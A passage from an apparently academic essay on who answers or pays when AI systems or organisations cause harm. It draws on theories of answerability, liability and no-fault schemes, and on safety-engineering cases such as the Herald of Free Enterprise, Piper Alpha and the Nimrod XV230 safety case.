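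Kiener thinks that people who each contribute to a harm can each be answerable for all of it. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan buys tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, the tyres lose their grip, and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed and both had to guard against crashes, so Kiener holds each of them answerable for the whole crash. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer, and we may reasonably approach others first, but she is still answerable. Only people who contributed nothing are not answerable.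 If Carol had written a backup system that would also have failed, but never came into use, she would owe the victims no answer.

In the hospital case, the purchasing manager, the vendor engineer, the chief information officer and various people at the supplier all contributed to the shortage, and each had some obligation to guard against shortages. There is therefore too much responsibility rather than too little, which Kiener calls *responsibility abundance*. We cannot realistically hold everyone answerable, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few.

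A duty assigned in advance is a good way out of this dilemma. If the hospital has already given the chief information officer the duty to explain any shortage to the family, the family can go to him without being arbitrary. Kiener gives voluntary acts a similar function. He argued earlier that suitably placed people could make themselves responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons simply by declaring it. Da Silva reports that Kiener limited this to answerability, since nobody can accept fault at will. Kiener now answers the objection that a declaration cannot create responsibility out of nothing by arguing that many people are already answerable, and that the one who comes forward gives the others permission to hold him answerable.

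Strict answerability fits the reviewer badly, although a scheme of assigned duties relies on her most. She did not cause the harmful decision but failed to stop it, mostly because it was never in her sample. Kiener's condition requires a person to cause the harm or contribute to it, and he deliberately leaves aside the difficult question of omissions. Her not looking could be called a contribution, although nobody had asked her to look. Kiener mentions that without the causal condition, everyone with a relevant obligation could be answerable, which would include her and add to the abundance of answerable people. It may be better to say that she owes the family an answer only if answering is itself one of her duties.

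Kiener also considers the objection that strict answerability leaves the blame gap open. He replies that a gap exists only where something absent is needed, and that once people have a fair practice of answering to one another, blame is not needed unless the answers reveal a fault. This is right about the 0.2 harmful decisions a month that pass when the reviewer checks everything, since nobody deserves blame for them. It is also a reason to question people other than the reviewer, because an inquiry limited to whether she had checked her 5 per cent would miss the manager's judgement that 5 per cent was enough.

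### Accepting responsibility in advance

When many people could be held responsible for a harm, it may seem simpler to choose one person in advance. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this for military robots. A person of high standing would agree beforehand to be responsible for whatever the robots did, even if the agreement was her only connection to it. In return for accepting the risk, she would have the prestige of the office.

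The objection is that the army would be rewarding someone for being its scapegoat. A possible reply is that a scapegoat is usually someone powerless whom others pick after the event, whereas this person is powerful, agrees freely, knows beforehand what she is agreeing to, and gets something in return.

This reply depends heavily on consent, as a case that Da Silva borrows from Himmelreich and Lawford-Smith shows. A large corporation has contaminated a water supply. It asks an after-hours cleaner, who had nothing to do with the contamination, to resign and make a large charitable donation on the company's behalf. Himmelreich and Lawford-Smith accept the arrangement if the cleaner is free to refuse and the company pays him well. Da Silva does not, and points out that the cleaner cannot provide everything people want from someone responsible. He can hand over money and leave, but an apology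 from him would be absurd. Even if consent and a reward make the arrangement fair to the cleaner, they do not make it satisfactory to the people who drank the water.

Requiring the responsible person to have high standing would exclude the cleaner, but for the wrong reason. A famous general who knows nothing about the robots is no more use to a victim than the cleaner is. The requirement would also exclude, for the same wrong reason, the person chosen in another of Da Silva's cases. In that case, the licence for a diagnostic tool requires its developers to name somebody who will be responsible for its errors. A lottery picks one of the teams, and the team votes for its least popular member, who had mostly just helped out.

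Champagne and Tonkens's proposal works better if the person who accepts responsibility also controls the standard. Suppose the hospital's chief executive decides how many of the agent's orders the reviewer checks, and has agreed to face the family of every patient harmed by an order that passes. She would have a strong personal reason not to settle for checking 5 per cent. She could also truthfully tell the family why she had thought the checking sufficient. She would no longer be a scapegoat, because she had made a decision that mattered, whereas her signature on the agreement only ensures that the family know whom to ask.

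### Paying without finding a culprit

A patient who is injured although everyone met their duties may need money for a wheelchair as well as an answer. To guarantee that compensation, the law has to make somebody pay regardless of fault, and it does not always do so. Juzaszek quotes two rules from the Polish Civil Code that show both possibilities. Someone who has to supervise a young child must pay for any damage the child does, unless he supervised properly or the damage would have happened anyway. A business that manufactures a hazardous product is liable for the damage it causes, without any such exception. If the law treated the ordering agent like a child, a reviewer who had checked her 5 per cent would owe nothing, and neither would anyone else, so the patient would bear the loss. If the law treated it like a hazardous product, the manufacturer would have to pay.

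The manufacturer's rule is an example of *strict liability*. Christian List would require somebody to accept strict liability for an AI system before it may go on the market. According to Da Silva, he regards this as a second-best solution for cases in which the system itself cannot be responsible. Strict liability differs from the bargain over military robots because the person or company accepts an obligation to pay, which anyone can do without pretending to be at fault. It also differs from strict answerability. As Kiener explains, a strictly answerable person can escape blame by showing that he took proper care, but proof of care makes no difference to strict liability. A strictly liable firm can therefore pay the family without explaining anything to them.

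A *no-fault compensation fund* also removes the liable party. In the early 1970s New Zealand extended such a scheme from accidents at work to almost all accidental personal injuries. Instead of suing, an injured person there applies to a state agency, the Accident Compensation Corporation, which is funded by compulsory levies and general taxation. It covers hospital and medical costs, 80 per cent of average weekly earnings, rehabilitation, transport, and compensation for lasting impairment. Whoever caused the injury pays no damages but may still face criminal charges. Da Silva finds this kind of scheme plausible for medical AI.

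In later work, Enoch objected that even an idealised version of the New Zealand scheme lacks something, because nobody who caused an injury takes responsibility for it. Juzaszek replies that if people are not responsible for the results of bad luck, as Enoch himself believes, the scheme is complete. Neither position seems quite right about the hospital. Payment from the fund would not give the family an explanation of the shortage, but a hospital could still require its chief information officer to provide one, and he could speak more freely if he knew that his explanation would not lead to a lawsuit against the hospital.

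| Arrangement | Does it pay the patient? | Does it give the family someone to question? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking responsibility afterwards (Enoch) | Only if the person chooses to pay | Yes, if anyone comes forward |
| Strict moral answerability (Kiener) | No | Yes, and usually several people |
| A person of standing accepts responsibility in advance (Champagne and Tonkens) | Not unless she also agrees to pay | It gives them a name, but not necessarily anyone who knows what happened |
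| Strict liability (List) | Yes, as long as the liable party has the money | It gives them someone to claim from, who need not explain anything |
| No-fault fund | Yes | No |

The third arrangement may provide neither money nor an explanation, since a person of high standing can accept responsibility without being able to pay or having anything to explain. A duty to monitor may also provide neither, because it requires nothing more after the harm from a reviewer who has carried it out. A family who need both will usually need two arrangements, such as a fund or liable company to pay them and a named person who has to answer their questions.

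Strict liability and a compensation fund may pay each injured patient the same amount but lead to different numbers of injuries. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an injured patient receives £50,000 and each check costs £1 as before. If the hospital is strictly liable, checking and compensation together cost it an average of £96,000 a month when it checks 5 per cent of decisions, £60,000 when it checks half, and £20,000 when it checks them all, so it spends least by checking them all. If a fund pays the patients and charges every hospital the same levy, the hospital spends least by checking 5 per cent, which costs it £500. The same is true if the hospital pays only for breaches and the required standard is 5 per cent.

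A fund can avoid this by charging each hospital according to the risk it creates, an idea Juzaszek mentions in passing. The hospital that checks 5 per cent would then pay for nearly two injuries a month, and the hospital that checks everything would pay for one injury every five months. To set the levy, the fund would need to know how much each hospital checks and how often its reviewers miss something.

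Who accepts strict liability also matters. List's requirement applies before a system reaches the market, so it would naturally fall on the vendor of the ordering agent. The vendor can reduce the share of decisions that are harmful, perhaps from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000, which would help every hospital that uses the agent, but it cannot make any of them hire a reviewer. If the vendor pays for every injury, a hospital has no financial reason to check anything. The vendor has less reason to improve the agent if the hospital pays instead. Splitting the payments would give each a reason to do its part, though a weaker one than if it bore the whole cost.

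## Named duty holders in safety engineering

Making a hospital or a vendor pay gives it a reason to prevent harm, but does not settle who inside the organisation must do so. Regulations in shipping, aviation and offshore oil settle this by assigning safety duties to a particular post or company before anything goes wrong. Shipping adopted such a rule after a ferry disaster for which the English courts convicted nobody.

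### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with her bow doors open. She was low at the bow, because the crew had filled ballast tanks so that the ramp at Zeebrugge could reach her upper vehicle deck. As she gathered speed, the sea came in through the doors. A ferry's vehicle deck has no walls across it, so the water ran to one side, and she capsized about four minutes after passing the outer harbour wall. The public inquiry under Mr Justice Sheen confirmed 188 deaths. The official toll is now 193, according to MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. (MAIB, the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, is the body that Britain set up after the disaster to investigate accidents at sea.)

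Sheen's report describes how the ship could sail with her doors open without anyone deciding that she should. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin and did not hear the call to stations. The bosun was the last man on the vehicle deck, but he had never thought it part of his duties to close the doors or to make sure someone was there to close them. A written instruction required the officer who loaded the deck to ensure that the doors were secure, but officers had come to read it as requiring them only to see that somebody was at the controls. The chief officer thought he saw the assistant bosun coming and left for the bridge, because another company order required the officer of the watch to be there about fifteen minutes before sailing. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. No head of department had reported a problem to him, and under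 his standing orders he was then to assume that the ship was ready for sea.

The company's managers on shore had received warnings. A sister ship had sailed with her doors open in 1983 because her assistant bosun was asleep too. In 1985 the captain of that ship asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. His request went round the managers, one of whom wrote back to ask whether he needed an indicator to show whether the deck storekeeper was awake and sober. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted the lights to its other ships. Sheen thought that such lights might well have prevented the disaster.

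He concluded that the whole company, from the board down, shared the fault, which he called "the disease of sloppiness". The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, still quotes the phrase in *Safety management and safety culture*, its account of the origins of its present rules.

### Why the prosecution failed

The inquiry suspended the captain's certificate for a year and the chief officer's for two. Prosecutors then charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. In October 1990 Mr Justice Turner stopped the trial of the company and five of the individuals for lack of evidence. *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the prosecution then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

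Turner accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but under English law's *identification principle*, a company was guilty only if somebody senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. To convict such a person, the prosecution had to show that he had ignored or failed to consider an obvious and serious risk. Turner found no evidence that a prudent marine superintendent or naval architect would have recognised sailing with open doors as such a risk. Because no senior individual could be shown to be guilty, the case against the company also failed.

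The prosecution could not get round this by adding up the lesser faults of several people. Suppose one manager ignored the request for a light, another wrote contradictory orders, and a director never asked who was in charge of safety. Each may have been careless, but not careless enough for manslaughter. Manslaughter law did not allow a jury to combine their failings into one large failing of the company, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000).

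These rules favoured the arrangement that Sheen condemned. No single person at the ferry company was responsible for safety, so no one's neglect of it could count as the company's own. A company that had put a director in charge of safety would have been easier to convict.

Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if a gross failure in how it manages its activities causes a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure, so prosecutors no longer need to prove an individual guilty. Lion Steel, a manufacturer, pleaded guilty under the Act after an employee fell about 13 metres through a factory skylight in 2008 (Judge Gilbart's sentencing remarks, *R v Lion Steel*).

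A conviction under the 2007 Act still requires a gross failure. In *R v. Cornish and Maidstone Tunbridge Wells* (2016), which concerned a woman who died in hospital after a caesarean, the judge described the test for gross negligence as "a very high hurdle" and stopped the trial of both an anaesthetist and the hospital trust. The hospital case from the earlier sections would not lead to a conviction, since nobody in it fell below the standard. The Act therefore narrows the kind of blame gap left by the ferry disaster, which involved many small faults, but does not address harm without breach.

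The families of the dead had wanted both safer ferries and a law that could hold companies responsible. Eight years later, Spooner (1995) thought important changes were beginning in both areas but neither aim had been achieved. The families evidently did not regard either prevention or blame as a substitute for the other.

### The designated person ashore

The rules on prevention changed before the criminal law did. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted guidelines on ship management in 1989 and turned them into the International Safety Management (ISM) Code in 1993. The Code became compulsory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in July 1998 and for most other cargo ships in July 2002.

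Section 4 of the Code, in IMO's *Resolution A.741(18)* (1993), directs every shipping company to designate "a person or persons ashore having direct access to the highest level of management". This person has to monitor safety and pollution prevention in each ship's operation and ensure that the ships get adequate resources and support from shore.

In July 1986, the British government had recommended that every company operating ships designate somebody ashore to monitor the ships' safety. But companies were free to ignore the recommendation, and the Herald's owners had nobody in such a post when the disaster happened eight months later.

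In Goodin's terms, the designated person is responsible for an outcome and not just a task. He can monitor the ships by visiting them, reading accident reports and talking to the captains. His power to intervene is weaker, because he usually cannot order new equipment and has to persuade somebody who can. He therefore needs access to the top. AFCAN, an association of French ship captains, takes "highest level" to mean primarily the level that decides about money. If the designated person could reach only the head of the technical department, he would be responsible for resources that neither of them controlled.

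Britain let companies choose the person. *MGN 40*, a notice from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), points out that the regulations do not specify who it should be or what qualifications they need. The agency still expected companies to choose someone with good experience of running ships and to provide authority and resources to match the role. IMO has since added guidance on training and experience, which its *ISM Code* (2018) prints alongside the rules.

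The Code surrounds the post with a safety management system, which works roughly as follows.

1. The company writes down how it operates its ships safely, who has authority over what, and what crews do in an emergency.
2. Crews report accidents, dangerous situations and departures from the procedures, and the company investigates them and corrects what was wrong.
3. The company audits itself, and the country whose flag the ship flies audits the company and the ship.
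4. If the audits are satisfactory, the company receives one certificate and each ship another. Both normally last five years, with further audits in between.

Many countries leave the external audits to classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships. Britain kept the audits within government, according to the MCA's *MSIS 2 International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships*. A ship without valid certificates cannot lawfully trade, and port inspectors can detain it.

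Under this system, the captain who asked for a warning light in 1985 could have written to a designated person whose job was to take the matter further. If the managers had replied with a joke, that person could have gone to the board. The board might still have refused, but it would have done so knowingly. One difficulty at the trial was showing that anyone senior had faced an obvious risk, and a written warning to a director is good evidence of that. The role that shipping created after blame had failed therefore also makes it easier to blame directors.

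### Three other schemes

Several schemes besides shipping's name a duty holder in advance. They differ in whether the duty falls on an individual or an organisation, and in whether anyone must approve the arrangements before work begins.

| Scheme | Who holds the duty | What they must show in advance | Who checks | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISM Code (shipping) | The company, with a designated person ashore who monitors | A working safety management system | The flag state, or a body it authorises | Loss of certificates, detention of the ship |
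| Annex 19 (aviation) | The organisation, through one accountable executive | A safety management system that the authority accepts | The national aviation authority | Orders to correct faults, limits on the licence or its loss |
| 1974 Act (British workplaces) | The employer | A risk assessment and, above a small size, a written safety policy, but no prior approval | Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive or the local council | Orders to improve or stop work, prosecution, unlimited fines |
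| Safety case (offshore platforms) | The operator or owner of the installation | A case that the regulator accepts before operation | The regulator and independent verifiers | No permission to operate, orders to stop, prosecution |

**The accountable executive.** In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another United Nations agency, adopted Annex 19, the part of the international aviation convention that deals with safety management. The annex requires airlines, airports, repair firms and air traffic services to identify one person who is accountable for the safety management system, whatever other functions that person has. In an airline this is normally the chief executive. Unlike a designated person ashore, who has access to the people who control the money, the accountable executive controls it.

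Suppose an airline's pilots report that they often come in too fast at one mountain airport. A safety manager, whom the airline must also appoint, records this as a hazard and estimates how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. If the risk is too high, the airline changes the approach procedure or trains the pilots in a simulator. It then measures how often pilots still come in too fast, and changes something else if the figure does not fall. The accountable executive does none of this work personally. But if the safety manager asks for simulator time and the airline refuses to pay for it, the executive cannot excuse the refusal by saying that safety was the safety manager's job, because the executive remains accountable for safety after delegating the tasks.

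ICAO addresses its standards to governments, which write them into national law, and it cannot punish an airline itself. The consequences for an airline or its chief executive therefore vary from country to country.

**The employer's general duties.** The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies to almost every British workplace. Section 2 requires employers to ensure their employees' health, safety and welfare. Section 3 requires them to run their business without exposing other people, such as passengers and patients, to risks. Both duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable".

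Under this qualification, an employer may have to take precautions even when they cost more than they save. Since a mining case of 1949, the courts have compared the risk with the money, time and trouble of removing it, and have excused the employer only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In the calculation about the hospital's reviewer, random checking prevented one injury for every 5,556 checks at £1 each. If the hospital values preventing an injury at £4,000, checking costs more than it saves, but a court probably would not let the hospital stop, because £5,556 is not grossly disproportionate to £4,000. The employer must also prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

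A rail crash at Southall in west London shows how much easier it is to enforce a duty of this kind than to prove manslaughter. On 19 September 1997 an express train passed two warning signals before its driver saw a red one and braked. The train hit a freight train, killing seven people and injuring 151. Two devices on the express that could have prevented a driver from passing a red signal were switched off, and the driver was alone in the cab. The judge ruled that the train company could be guilty of manslaughter only if an individual with whom the law could identify it was also guilty. The company then pleaded guilty under section 3 of the 1974 Act. The judge fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management", as the Court of Appeal recorded, although the driver was the only employee prosecuted.

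Because section 3 places the duty on the employer, a prosecutor does not have to identify a guilty manager. British Steel had already tried to avoid conviction after a platform collapsed and killed a worker, arguing that its senior management had taken reasonable care. The court upheld the conviction because the Act would protect very few people if a company could escape liability whenever someone below senior management made the mistake. Such a conviction is still a form of blame, though milder than a manslaughter conviction. In the Southall case, the lawyer for the Attorney General argued that the public interest required the stronger condemnation too.

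**The safety case.** Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump and closed the opening with a metal plate that was probably not tight. When another pump failed that evening, the night shift started this one, not knowing that the valve was missing, and the escaping gas exploded. The fires that followed killed 167 people, many of them waiting in the accommodation block for helicopters that could not land.

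The platform's system of written permits was meant to prevent such mistakes. Workers needed a permit to dismantle equipment, and the next shift was supposed to see which permits were open. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, found that staff often did not follow the system and that managers had taken the absence of complaints as a sign that it worked. The captain of the Herald had relied on silence in much the same way. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before without discovering the weaknesses.

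Cullen's 1990 report recommended that the operator should have to argue that its platform is safe, rather than wait for an inspector to find something wrong. Regulations that followed in 1992 require the operator to identify everything that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak, a collision with a ship or a helicopter crash. The operator must estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, and show that its precautions reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It must also show that people can shelter from a fire and escape, and that its management system will keep the precautions working. The platform may not operate until the regulator accepts this safety case. The operator must then follow the safety case and revise it when the platform changes.

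The method has spread to other industries, including those that use AI. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), which also proposes a way to map responsibilities, describes the safety case as both forward-looking and backward-looking. Before an accident, it states the risks and who has to reduce them; afterwards, lawyers can use it to find out where the precautions failed. Someone who did their part diligently can use it in their defence, since it would be unreasonable to hold them liable.

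An operator can fairly cite an accepted safety case in its defence if the case was sound. But it can also use one to defend arrangements that nobody examined properly, a danger made notorious by the loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft in 2006. A regulator's acceptance is evidence that the operator took reasonable care, but not proof. Ryan and colleagues add that there is little agreement on good practice for machine learning, so a court has less to compare the document with.

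### Just culture

All four schemes depend on people reporting what goes wrong, including their own mistakes. They therefore need a just culture, which allows punishment for recklessness or deliberate harm but not for honest mistakes. In a no-blame culture, a pilot who flew drunk could avoid punishment by reporting it.

One common version separates three kinds of conduct. An *error* is a slip or lapse, such as misreading a label. The organisation supports the person and looks for ways to make the slip less likely. *At-risk behaviour* is a shortcut whose danger the person has stopped noticing, often because everybody takes it. It calls for coaching and for changing whatever made the shortcut attractive. *Reckless behaviour* is consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk, and it deserves discipline. The category does not depend on the result, so a nurse who misreads a label has made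 an error whether or not the patient is harmed.

On the Herald, the assistant bosun's sleep looks like a lapse, and the chief officer's early departure looks like a shortcut that his colleagues also took. The manager who mocked the request for a warning light is harder to classify. He may never have seriously imagined a ship sailing with her doors open, but considering such risks was part of his job.

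To sort such cases, investigators often use a *substitution test*. They ask whether another person with similar training and experience would probably have done the same in the same situation. If so, punishing this one would achieve little, because the next person in the post is likely to repeat the mistake. The test is weak if investigators choose the comparison from inside a careless organisation. At the ferry company, almost any other manager might have ignored the request, so investigators would end up excusing all of them. They should instead compare the person with someone competent who has not picked up the organisation's habits.

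American aviation has used a version of this bargain since 1976. Pilots and others can report dangerous events to NASA, which removes their names before passing on what it learns. If the aviation regulator later finds that a reporter broke a rule, it waives the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent, the report was sent within ten days, and the reporter had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. Annex 19 similarly calls for governments to protect safety reports from use in disciplinary and criminal proceedings, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

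None of these arrangements abolishes blame. Even the 1974 Act, which places its main duties on the employer, allows a director to be prosecuted if the company's offence resulted from his consent or neglect. But the arrangements do change where an inquiry begins. In the hospital, investigators would first ask how the shelf came to be empty, and would examine the ward manager's conduct only if the answer pointed to it.

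It also matters who decides that conduct was reckless. If the ward manager's superior decides, he may call her reckless to avoid admitting that he gave her too many wards. A panel that includes people from outside her chain of command would be less tempted to do so. But even a fair panel cannot promise her immunity, because the police and the courts can disagree with it.

### Whether named duties reduce accidents

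Evidence that these schemes work is much scarcer than their wide adoption suggests. In Great Britain, 651 employees died in accidents at work in 1974, compared with 138 workers, including the self-employed, in 2023/24. The Act may well have contributed to the fall, but over the same period Britain closed most of its coal mines and many of its steelworks, machinery improved, and millions of people moved into offices and shops. The figures don't show how much of the fall came from the Act and how much from there being fewer dangerous jobs.

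It is also hard to tell how much named duty holders have improved ferry safety, because other safety rules changed too. After the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized, and again after the Estonia sank in the Baltic in 1994, governments tightened the rules on how ferries must be built and how well they must stay afloat when damaged. If fewer ferries capsize today, stronger doors and better stability may explain more of the improvement than the appointment of a duty holder ashore.

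Disasters are also too rare for a simple count to show much. Suppose a country's ferries have an average of one disaster every four years (an invented figure). Even if the Code made no difference, there would be about a 14 per cent chance of eight years without a disaster. A clean record of that length would therefore be weak evidence that the Code works.

Minor incidents are more common, but counting reports of them can mislead. A shipping company's crews might make 100 dangerous mistakes a year and report 10. After the company appoints a designated person whom the crews trust, they might make 80 mistakes and report 40. Reported incidents would have quadrupled even though the ships had become safer. Counting events that are hard to hide, such as deaths and lost ships, is more reliable.

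The ISM Code applied to tankers from 1998 and to most general cargo ships from 2002, so comparing the two groups tests its effect better than comparing accidents before and after it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that between the mid-1990s and 2001 serious accidents fell from 20 to 14 a year per thousand tankers, and from 20 to 17 per thousand cargo ships. Something other than the Code presumably caused the fall of 3 among cargo ships, so at most 3 of the fall of 6 among tankers would be due to the Code. Even real figures would need careful interpretation, because tankers were changing to double hulls in those years, and a company with both kinds of ship may have introduced the Code on all of them at once.

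Reviews of the research on safety management systems are cautiously favourable. In 2007 Lynda Robson and colleagues found mostly positive results from these systems in ordinary workplaces, but judged the studies too few, too varied and too weak to support a recommendation for or against them. A 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau identified 37 relevant articles among about two thousand. It concluded that the systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but that it was unclear whether any one element mattered more than the others.

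The most important gap for the proposal to assign duties to named roles is the uncertainty about which elements of a safety system work. Companies adopt the named person together with audits, written procedures, training and incident reports, so researchers who study the whole system cannot tell what the named person adds. A company that appoints a capable person and listens to her is also likely to have been well run already. Researchers would need to compare organisations with otherwise similar systems, only some of which had a named duty holder, preferably chosen by lottery. A hospital group could give all its wards the same software and alarms, assign a named person to watch the drug supply in only some of them, and count missed doses rather than reported problems.

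## The objection that a named role is only a formality

If such a trial found that wards with a named person missed fewer doses, other hospitals would have a reason to name someone too. But they could easily copy the title and leave out whatever made it work. A common complaint about assigned duties is that a named role is only a name on a form. The complaint can mean three things:

- The role is *empty*: its holder has no power to change anything.
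- The role is a *ritual*: its holder produces documents, but the documents make nobody safer.
- The role is a *trap*: its holder absorbs blame that belongs to other people.

Suppose the ward manager must compare the shelf with the patient list every evening. Her role is empty if the bed office ignores her requests to hold back a transfer. It is a ritual if she copies yesterday's figures onto today's form and the auditors check only that each form is signed. It is a trap if the bed agent moves a patient after she has gone home and the hospital answers the family's complaint by producing the form she signed.

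| Version | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The holder asks for changes and nobody makes them | The holder has stopped or delayed work that someone senior wanted to continue |
| Ritual | The people who do the work have never seen the documents, and the holder misses errors planted as a test | The documents have led to repairs, and the holder finds the planted errors |
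| Trap | After an accident the holder pays for failings that others controlled, and no court examines theirs | Penalties fall on people roughly according to what they could have changed |

A holder who has never stopped anything may be powerless, or may have had nothing to stop, so the absence of refusals is weak evidence that the role is a formality. Planting errors is a better test. The reviewer of the hospital's ordering agent recognises nine out of ten harmful decisions when she sees them. If the hospital slips 20 faulty orders into her sample, she should miss about two, and her chance of missing five or more is only about 4 per cent. If she misses ten, she is probably not reading all the orders.

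### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Since 2002, regulations had required a safety case for every military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case. A Ministry of Defence project team managed the contract and completed the final phase, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books'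 *Normalisation of Deviance*.

In the review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. At the handover meetings, BAE gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team also signed it off, and later rated the fire hazard as tolerable. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

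The Nimrod safety case closely fits the description of a ritual. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they were unlikely to conclude otherwise. Other military safety cases had similar faults. In some consultancies, secretaries had prepared them. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and their bulk helped consultants justify their invoices.

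Many people held titles that implied responsibility. Haddon-Cave singled out ten individuals for significant criticism, including BAE's chief airworthiness engineer, the leader and the safety manager of the ministry's project team, and QinetiQ's technical assurance manager. Two of the ten were successive chiefs of defence logistics, who had presided over years of cuts and reorganisation.

Most of these posts came with some power. The team leader could have refused to sign, and the safety manager could have read the reports. The person who actually managed the project for the ministry was in a weaker position, because the team had chosen someone relatively junior and supervised them inadequately. Power was also moving away from the people who knew the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, described how budgets and decisions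 had moved to offices far from the front line, and how the organisation had become so complex that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what. Meanwhile, the logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by a fifth in five years. The Nimrod's safety manager had some power to object, but worked in an organisation that mainly rewarded saving money.

### Safety work and the safety of work

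Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, give a reason to expect milder versions of the Nimrod case everywhere, even if the Nimrod itself was unusually bad. They distinguish *safety work*, which is what an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as writing procedures and holding briefings, from the *safety of work*, which is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. It may prevent injuries, but it also has other purposes, and they hold that nobody can understand it without looking at those.

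They divide safety work into four kinds, listed in *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post hostile to the paper. In the hospital, a meeting at which the chief executive says patients come first would be *social* safety work. A file showing the regulator how the hospital supervises its agents would be *demonstrated*. A rule that someone must count the boxes every evening would be *administrative*, and a larger reserve on the shelf would be *physical*. Only the larger reserve puts a dose within reach by itself. The rule can do so if somebody acts on the count, while the meeting and the file work even less directly.

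Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrate on the social, demonstrated and administrative kinds of safety work, because physical changes are hard for them to make within their organisations. Many could not say what a given task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' aims, those aims took priority. These findings connect the empty role with the ritual, because someone who cannot get a pump replaced can still write procedures about it, and may write many over time.

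The ethnography is limited evidence about duty holders. A safety adviser makes recommendations to managers, whereas an airline's accountable executive controls the money, so managers' priorities are much less of an obstacle for the executive. A document meant to reassure may also still be useful. A good safety case is supposed to persuade a regulator, and a hospital may discover a hazard while trying to show that it has none. But the regulator may accept the reassurance without asking about the hazard.

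Regulators can encourage this. One question at *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session where the Australian regulator Comcare hosted Provan and Rae, was what evidence justifies regulating management systems as an indirect way of protecting front-line workers. Haddon-Cave recounts that witnesses had raised a similar worry at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good. Another witness thought it completely ineffective to have outside consultants write a safety case. Executives who had involved their own employees said they were surprised by how much the employees contributed.

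Haddon-Cave therefore recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, keep them short and give front-line crews a major part in the work. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

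### What the reformed duty holders can do

Haddon-Cave found too many titles and too little responsibility, but he still wanted named roles, with tighter lines of responsibility and clearly identified duty holders. The Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry set up in April 2010, now regulates these posts through *RA 1020* (November 2024 version).

The regulation creates three levels of duty holder. The head of each service is its senior duty holder and appoints operating and delivery duty holders by name. They must formally accept the responsibility. Each is personally accountable for keeping the risk to life from the flying in his or her area tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The main answers to the charge of emptiness are these:

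- A duty holder who cannot show that a risk meets this standard should stop routine flying.
- An operating duty holder should have "all the levers necessary" to manage the risk, and has a right of direct access to the head of the service.
- The ordinary chain of command may not direct or try to influence a duty holder's decisions about air safety.
- If a duty holder objects to a budget cut or another plan on safety grounds, the objection goes on record and stays visible for as long as it stands.
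- If senior officers or officials overrule the objection in the annual budget, one of them, of at least two-star rank or its equivalent, has to own the decision by name. Even then, nobody can oblige the duty holder to accept the risk.

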